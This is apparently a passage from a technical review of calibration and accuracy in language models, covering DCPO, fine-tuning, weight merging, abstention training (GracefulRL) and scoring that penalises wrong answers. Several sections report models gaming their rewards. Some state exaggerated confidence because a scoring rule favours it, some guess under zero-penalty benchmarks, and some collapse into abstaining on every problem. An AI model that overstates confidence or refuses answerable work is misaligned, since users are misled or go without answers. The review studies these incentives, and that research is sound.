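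But the resulting confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLVR had left the model with too little variety in its responses, or that learning both skills together helps each. DCPO, which trains both at once, had a much higher AUROC, for example 0.914 on AIME 2024. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and confidence rewards, so they don't show that training both at once made the difference.

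### Does DCPO reward honest confidence?

DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a model gets 60% of its attempts at a question right and can't tell which ones. Ignoring chance variation in the group average, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average penalties are:

- 0.24 for stating 60%, which is honest;
- 0.20 for stating 80%.

So the model does better by stating confidence that is more extreme than its accuracy. If it got 40% of answers right, its best choice would be to state 20% confidence. The gap is largest near 50% accuracy, where it reaches about 25 percentage points.

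Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives the right average confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the distance they use as a reward isn't such a rule. Squaring the distance would fix the example above, because the average squared penalty is smallest at 60%.

It wouldn't fix a second problem, which comes from the target. If a model can recognize the two right answers in a group of eight, its confidence in them should be close to 100%, but their target is 62.5%. The theorem allows this because it requires only that average confidence on a question match average accuracy, not that each confidence level be reliable.

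A reward that favors exaggerated confidence can still greatly lower ECE when a model starts out claiming near-certainty on everything. A model that stated only 0% or 100% confidence, and chose the wrong one for 14% of its answers, would have an ECE of 0.14. The version of DCPO that used only each answer's own result had an ECE of 0.138, although its reward encourages such extreme claims when the model is unsure.

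### Fine-tuning after alignment

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore calibration to a finished model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of tuned models to preference collapse. They trained their four models on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), but its loss is just the logarithmic score of the correct letter's probability, a proper scoring rule, so we would expect calibration to improve. The table shows results on new questions from the same sets.

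| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, CFT | ECE, before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 62.3% | 64.1% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

All four models became more accurate and better calibrated, and their conversation test scores changed little. The small gains in accuracy can't account for most of the fall in ECE. It's less certain that CFT calibrates models better than temperature scaling does. When Xiao and colleagues computed ECE with 14 groups of answers instead of 10, CFT did better in five of eight comparisons, counting those on ARC-Challenge. On the familiar question sets, temperature scaling also gave all four models lower class-wise ECE, which measures the calibration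 of every option's probability, than CFT did.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that fine-tuning makes confidence more reliable after reinforcement learning too. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, whose last training stage had used GRPO, on seven tasks and on judging its own answers. They measured confidence by label probabilities on tasks with fixed labels and by a variant of P(True) on open questions. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Further training on the same data with GRPO or DPO made confidence less reliable.

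The source of the example answers affected accuracy. When Xie and colleagues used the original solutions from GSM8K, accuracy on that test fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used the model's own correct solutions, it rose to 94.6%. The training covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so these results don't show how well the repair works on other tasks.

### Can a model be too accurate to calibrate?

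Xiao and colleagues argue that a repair can avoid the trade-off only when a model's accuracy is below a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration is impossible.

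The impossibility follows directly from the definition, because a model above the threshold with an ECE of zero would itself have been the target. But a simple change to the probabilities shows that no model can be above the threshold.

Suppose the target model gets 60% of four-option questions right, and a badly calibrated model gets 80% right. If we keep the second model's answers but always give the chosen option a probability of 80% and each of the other three 6.7%, the model still gets 80% right and its ECE is zero. The target is therefore not the most accurate calibrated model. The same argument works for any accuracy above 25%.

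Class-wise calibration requires a slightly different change. For all the questions on which the model chose A, the four probabilities become the shares of those questions on which A, B, C and D were right. The same applies to each of the other three choices. If B was right most often when the model chose A, this would change those answers to B and raise accuracy.

The non-calibratable regime is therefore empty if a model can assign any set of probabilities to the options, as Xiao and colleagues assume in their main theorems. Those theorems limit how close a model's probabilities can be to the target model's, but they don't put a lower limit on ECE, because two models can give different probabilities and both be calibrated. A real model might be unable to learn the change needed for calibration, but a formula applied to its output could make that change. The result might be as uninformative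 as Model C's constant 60% confidence, but ECE doesn't penalize that.

Xiao and colleagues did find a trade-off within one training method. They increased accuracy by also training the models to predict the text of the questions, then added a penalty on calibration error. The penalty compares a model's confidence in an answer with the accuracy of its answers at similar confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | ECE, no penalty | ECE, penalty |
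|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 89.6% | 83.4% | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2% | 60.2% | 0.122 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 88.5% | 85.1% | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9% | 83.0% | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The penalty improved ECE only for Vicuna, whose accuracy fell by 23 points. The other three models lost between 3 and 8 points of accuracy with practically no improvement in ECE. Training on the penalty alone reduced all four to roughly random guessing, with an ECE of 0.013 or less. These losses came from changing the weights that also determine the answer. Applying temperature scaling to the models trained without the penalty would have preserved all their accuracy.

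### Averaging the weights of two models

A developer with both the base model and the tuned one can combine their weights instead of training further. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested mixtures of the form

merged weights = (1 − w) × base weights + w × tuned weights

where w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 the tuned one. Their main results use a variant that moves along an arc between the two sets of weights, but the straight-line version behaves almost identically. Merging needs no labeled examples, and *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a method that improves calibration during training.

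The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and higher scores are safer.

| w | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
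| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

With w = 0.4, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original, and its ECE was less than half the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues found similar improvements in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The merged Llama-3.1-8B with w = 0.7 scored 33.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. The merged model's ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. The highest figures slightly overstate the benefit of merging, because they come from the best of nine mixtures on each test.

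So accuracy and calibration can improve together on multiple-choice knowledge questions. However, the 0.4 mixture loses about half of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions and almost a third of its score on hard mathematics. The 0.9 mixture keeps nearly all of both but loses most of the calibration gain. Even its small share of base weights cut the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2.

Hu and colleagues say that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, since all nine merged models scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. In any case, a developer would be replacing the tuned model, which scored 82.8.

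### Training a model to give several answers

A model can also represent uncertainty by giving more than one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, it might answer "tuberculosis, 40%; pneumonia, 30%; bronchitis, 30%." The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty for the three confidences. With only one answer, this is the same as RLCR's reward.

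They compared this with ordinary RLCR on medical diagnosis, a version of HotpotQA with missing information, and short programming tasks. For the single-answer model, they sampled three separate responses to make a set.

| Task | Answers per response | Accuracy of top answer | Right answers per set | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 55% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 43% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
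| HotpotQA | 1 | 17% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 3 | 19% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 1 | 27% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Programming | 3 | 48% | 1.38 | 0.37 |

The lists contained more right answers on all three tasks. In diagnosis, however, the first answer was right 12 percentage points less often. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the model has no reason to put its best diagnosis first. The large improvement in programming is partly due to a weak comparison, because even the untrained model got 37% right when asked for three programs.

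The HotpotQA result shows that a calibration reward can fail to change how a model already assigns confidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time. A better-calibrated total would usually have been far lower, but the model rarely produced one during training.

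## When is better calibration worth lower accuracy?

Whether to accept lower accuracy for better calibration depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If wrong answers do little harm, the more accurate model is the better choice, even if it is badly overconfident. As the harm grows, a less accurate model can become more useful if its confidence shows which answers to withhold.

### A price for wrong answers

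Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

Under Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold that rises with the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in RLVR, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

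The three imaginary models from the opening section show what Chow's rule requires of a model's confidence. Each answers 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and always states 99% confidence. Model B states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. Model C gets 60 right and always states 60%. In the table, each model applies the rule using its own stated confidence. The extra column shows Model A with its confidence corrected to 80%.

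| Penalty L | Threshold | A | A, corrected | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | −20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A scores 80 − 20L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Once Model B stops answering its 30% questions, it scores 45 − 5L. The two scores are equal when L is 35/15, or about 2.33, so Model B is the better choice if the penalty is higher than that.

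At a penalty of 3, overconfidence doesn't lower A's score, because a calibrated confidence of 80% would still be above the threshold. B wins there only because its confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. At a penalty of 9, the whole gap between A and B comes from overconfidence, since A answers when it should abstain. Correcting A's confidence would prevent these losses, but it would never give A a positive score at a penalty where B beats it and 80% is below the threshold.

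### Telling a model how its answers will be scored

Most benchmarks set the penalty at zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a reply with some factual errors might earn 5 or 6. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

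Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different way of scoring would favor a more cautious system. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, and then added a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

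The table shows the results under ordinary grading, with the questions as written. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues report at penalties of 0 and 1. The last column gives the penalty above which the check is worth using.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
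| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.3 |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. It would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it lowered all four accuracy scores, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out.

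The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. They expressed the penalty for wrong answers as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentives as a penalty of L when t = L / (1 + L), so 75% credit for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 3. The next table shows average scores per question.

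| Model | Penalty 0, no check | Penalty 0, check | Penalty 1, no check | Penalty 1, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But at a penalty of 0, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the judge picked the better of the two answers instead of rejecting pairs that disagreed. The improvement in accuracy therefore comes from having a second attempt to choose from, and the same method might also have raised accuracy under ordinary grading.

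Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 under ordinary prompts to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So these models could identify their doubtful answers to some extent. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered far too often without the check. Their scores were negative, and they would have done better by answering nothing.

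Ordinary accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to guess. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 that guessing was free, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Kalai and colleagues found that the same instruction reversed the order of two smaller OpenAI models:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
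| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With ordinary prompts, o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores better once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.08 points. GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to skip. About 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, which suggests that about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right.

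Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompts are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a model what confidence they require. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". They ran the four large models at default settings without adjusting for cost, so the results aren't a fair ranking of those models.

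### How current models balance answering and abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

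Scores have risen a great deal since then. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered.

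Choosing between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon is much like choosing between A and B. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 if neither changed its behavior. But Fable 5.1 might well abstain more if a prompt stated that penalty, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment generally did.

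Artificial Analysis calculates the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right. Fable 5.1's rate is therefore about 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%. A low rate on its own doesn't show how many questions a model can answer, since a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

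Anthropic also subtracts wrong answers from right ones when it tests factual knowledge. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on a set of hard questions and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong, so its net score was 33. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the same responses would score −21.

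More recent Claude models show that a developer can move along this trade-off without changing the net score much. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but within the margin of error, so the extra right and wrong answers must be roughly equal in number. The change helps users who gain more from a right answer than they lose from an error, but hurts everyone else.

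These tests measure how well a model decides when to abstain at one particular penalty, but not whether the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, which a user with a different penalty would need to know.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can build the penalty into training. Arora and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. In mathematics, the fallback was saying "I don't know". In other settings, it could be undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. The value c works like the credit for abstaining in an open rubric, so c = 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4.

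This reward has the right optimum, but ordinary training can fail to reach it. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and the reward for abstaining, c, is 0.4, abstaining has twice the expected reward of trying. The model learns to abstain more often, so it has fewer successful attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues show that the training signal shrinks toward zero as the model gets closer to always abstaining.

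A simplified model with one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes shows how severe this is. Write P(S), P(F) and P(E) for the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary training maximizes

P(S) + c × P(F)

Suppose that the model now succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and abstains the rest of the time. With c = 0.4, the push toward success is about 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

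(1 − c) × ln P(S) + c × ln(1 − P(E))

The logarithm of P(S) falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the push toward success is now about 0.6, a thousand times larger. Only success counts when c is 0, and avoiding errors counts for more as c rises.

In a maze with an easily reached safe square, a small network trained with GRPO or RLOO and c = 0.4 did collapse, soon going to the safe square every time. With RLOO, the network stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1 and went only there at every tested value from 0.3 upward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on mathematics with RLOO and c = 0.4, also came to abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%. Arora and colleagues argue that training abstention directly with methods such as GRPO and PPO is fragile, and cite several other teams that have done so, including Wu and colleagues (2026).

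They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Base to work at five levels of caution. A line in the prompt set the level, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful and not guessing (c = 0.8). On AIME competition problems, moving from the boldest level to the most cautious cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. By the same calculation as before, the cautious setting is better whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points.

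Even so, the cautious setting answered too often to maximize its reward. The bold setting had an error rate of 79.1%, so it solved at most 20.9% of the problems, which means the cautious one solved at most 17.8%. At most two-thirds of the cautious setting's answers were right, but with c = 0.8, answering increases the expected reward only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Its average reward was at most 0.76, while abstaining on every problem would have earned 0.80. The AIME problems are harder than many of the problems it was trained on, which may be why it misjudged its chances of being right.

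Arora and colleagues trained a model with RLCR and told it to answer only when its confidence was above a chosen threshold. GracefulRL also gave more correct answers than this model for the same number of errors. But the RLCR model states its confidence, so users can set the threshold anywhere on the scale, while the GracefulRL model learned only five settings.

Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable and underspecified questions on topics such as history and medicine. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should and on few others. The score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size.

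Rewarding caution can even increase the number of successes. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles from Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, and tested it on 500 new, longer puzzles. The fallback was to reach the end of the game without hitting a mine, even if some safe squares were still covered.

| Training | Success | Error |
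|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its last chance to win. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the other models to positions that were easier to win from. Caution can't help in this way when a model gives a single answer to a factual question, so this result may apply mainly to tasks with many steps.

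### Using confidence to get more answers right

A model's confidence can also raise accuracy when a system has several answers to choose from. Damani and colleagues showed this by weighting votes by the RLCR model's stated confidence. Suppose a model answers a question about a date five times, giving 1912 three times with 30% confidence each and 1915 twice with 80% confidence each. A majority vote picks 1912, but weighting the votes by confidence picks 1915, by 1.6 to 0.9.

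If the model claimed 99% every time, the weighted vote would give the same result as the majority vote. Halving all the confidences would leave the winner unchanged, so weighted voting can work with a model that is overconfident or underconfident by a constant factor. But it can still pick a wrong answer even when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. If the model stated 90% for 1912 and 99% for 1915, its AUROC would be unaffected, but 1912 would win by 2.70 to 1.98.

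Accurate probabilities allow better ways of combining answers, too. Take a yes-or-no question with no reason to favor either side beforehand. One source says yes with 90% confidence and two say no with 70%. If all three are calibrated and make mistakes independently, the odds in favor of yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 1.65

so yes has about a 62% chance of being right, although both a majority vote and a sum of the confidences would favor no. Repeated samples from one model are rarely independent, because the model can make the same mistake each time. Treating them as independent would then make the combined answer overconfident.

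A system can also pass doubtful questions to another model. Suppose that Model B keeps its 50 high-confidence questions, of which it gets 45 right, and sends the rest to Model A. If A would get x of B's 50 questions right, the pair gets 45 + (80 − x) right. This is better than the 80 that A gets alone only if x is below 45, which means B is more accurate than A on the questions it keeps. If they are equally accurate on those questions, the total stays at 80, but A answers only half the questions, which saves money if A is the more expensive model.

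### How people respond to confidence

A model's expressed uncertainty helps users only if they act on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier studies, write that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. They are likely to act on a wrong answer stated confidently and to double-check a correct one stated hesitantly.

We can roughly estimate how this affects the comparison between Models A and B by using the reliance rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, about 90% for plain answers and 10% for hedged ones. Suppose that A never hedges, B hedges its 50 low-confidence answers, and users look up whatever they don't rely on.

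| Model | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, never hedging | 72 | 18 | 72 − 18L |
| A, always hedging | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2L |
| B, hedging when unsure | 42 | 8 | 42 − 8L |

B now overtakes the plain-spoken A at a penalty of 3 instead of 2.33, because users still act on a few of B's bad answers and ignore some of A's even without a warning. The calculation assumes that users' reliance depends only on wording, but in real use people could also judge the answer itself and learn from experience how far to trust the model.

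The second row shows how an accurate model can be of little use. If A hedged every answer, people would use only a tenth of its right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count this as a calibration failure, because hedging every answer gives no useful signal.

Other programs increasingly use models' outputs. When several models work in sequence, with one finding documents and another acting on them, the system can use their confidence to decide whether to go ahead, ask a person or stop. A program can apply Chow's rule exactly, so it gains more than a person does from accurate confidence estimates. But it will also act on an inflated estimate that a person might doubt, and pass the error to the next step.

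### The case for putting accuracy first

Abstaining usually costs something. Someone has to look up the answer, ask an expert or do without. If that costs k points, a model should answer when

p > (L − k) / (1 + L)

When the error penalty is 1, adding a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 25%. If the abstention penalty is at least as large as the error penalty, the model should always answer. In the comparison between A and B, an abstention penalty of 0.5 raises the break-even error penalty from 2.33 to 4, because B leaves 50 questions unanswered.

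Errors also do less harm when they are easy to detect. A programmer who runs every suggestion through a reliable set of tests loses little more than time on a bad one, and so would prefer a model that solves more problems to one that is better calibrated. The same is true of someone who wants ideas to investigate and will check them all anyway.

Temperature scaling and similar corrections can fix some kinds of miscalibration after training, but they can't add right answers. This favors training for accuracy first if the resulting model is only uniformly overconfident. The argument is weaker if training has also removed the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers, which are harder to restore.

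The hardest practical problem is that a developer doesn't know how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published model guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. The right penalty varies by request. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator, and users seldom say how harmful an error would be. A model that abstains below a fixed confidence threshold will answer too rarely for the first request or too often for the second. A model that gives its best answer with an accurate probability lets the user choose the threshold, although many users would prefer not to see a guess about the elevator at all.
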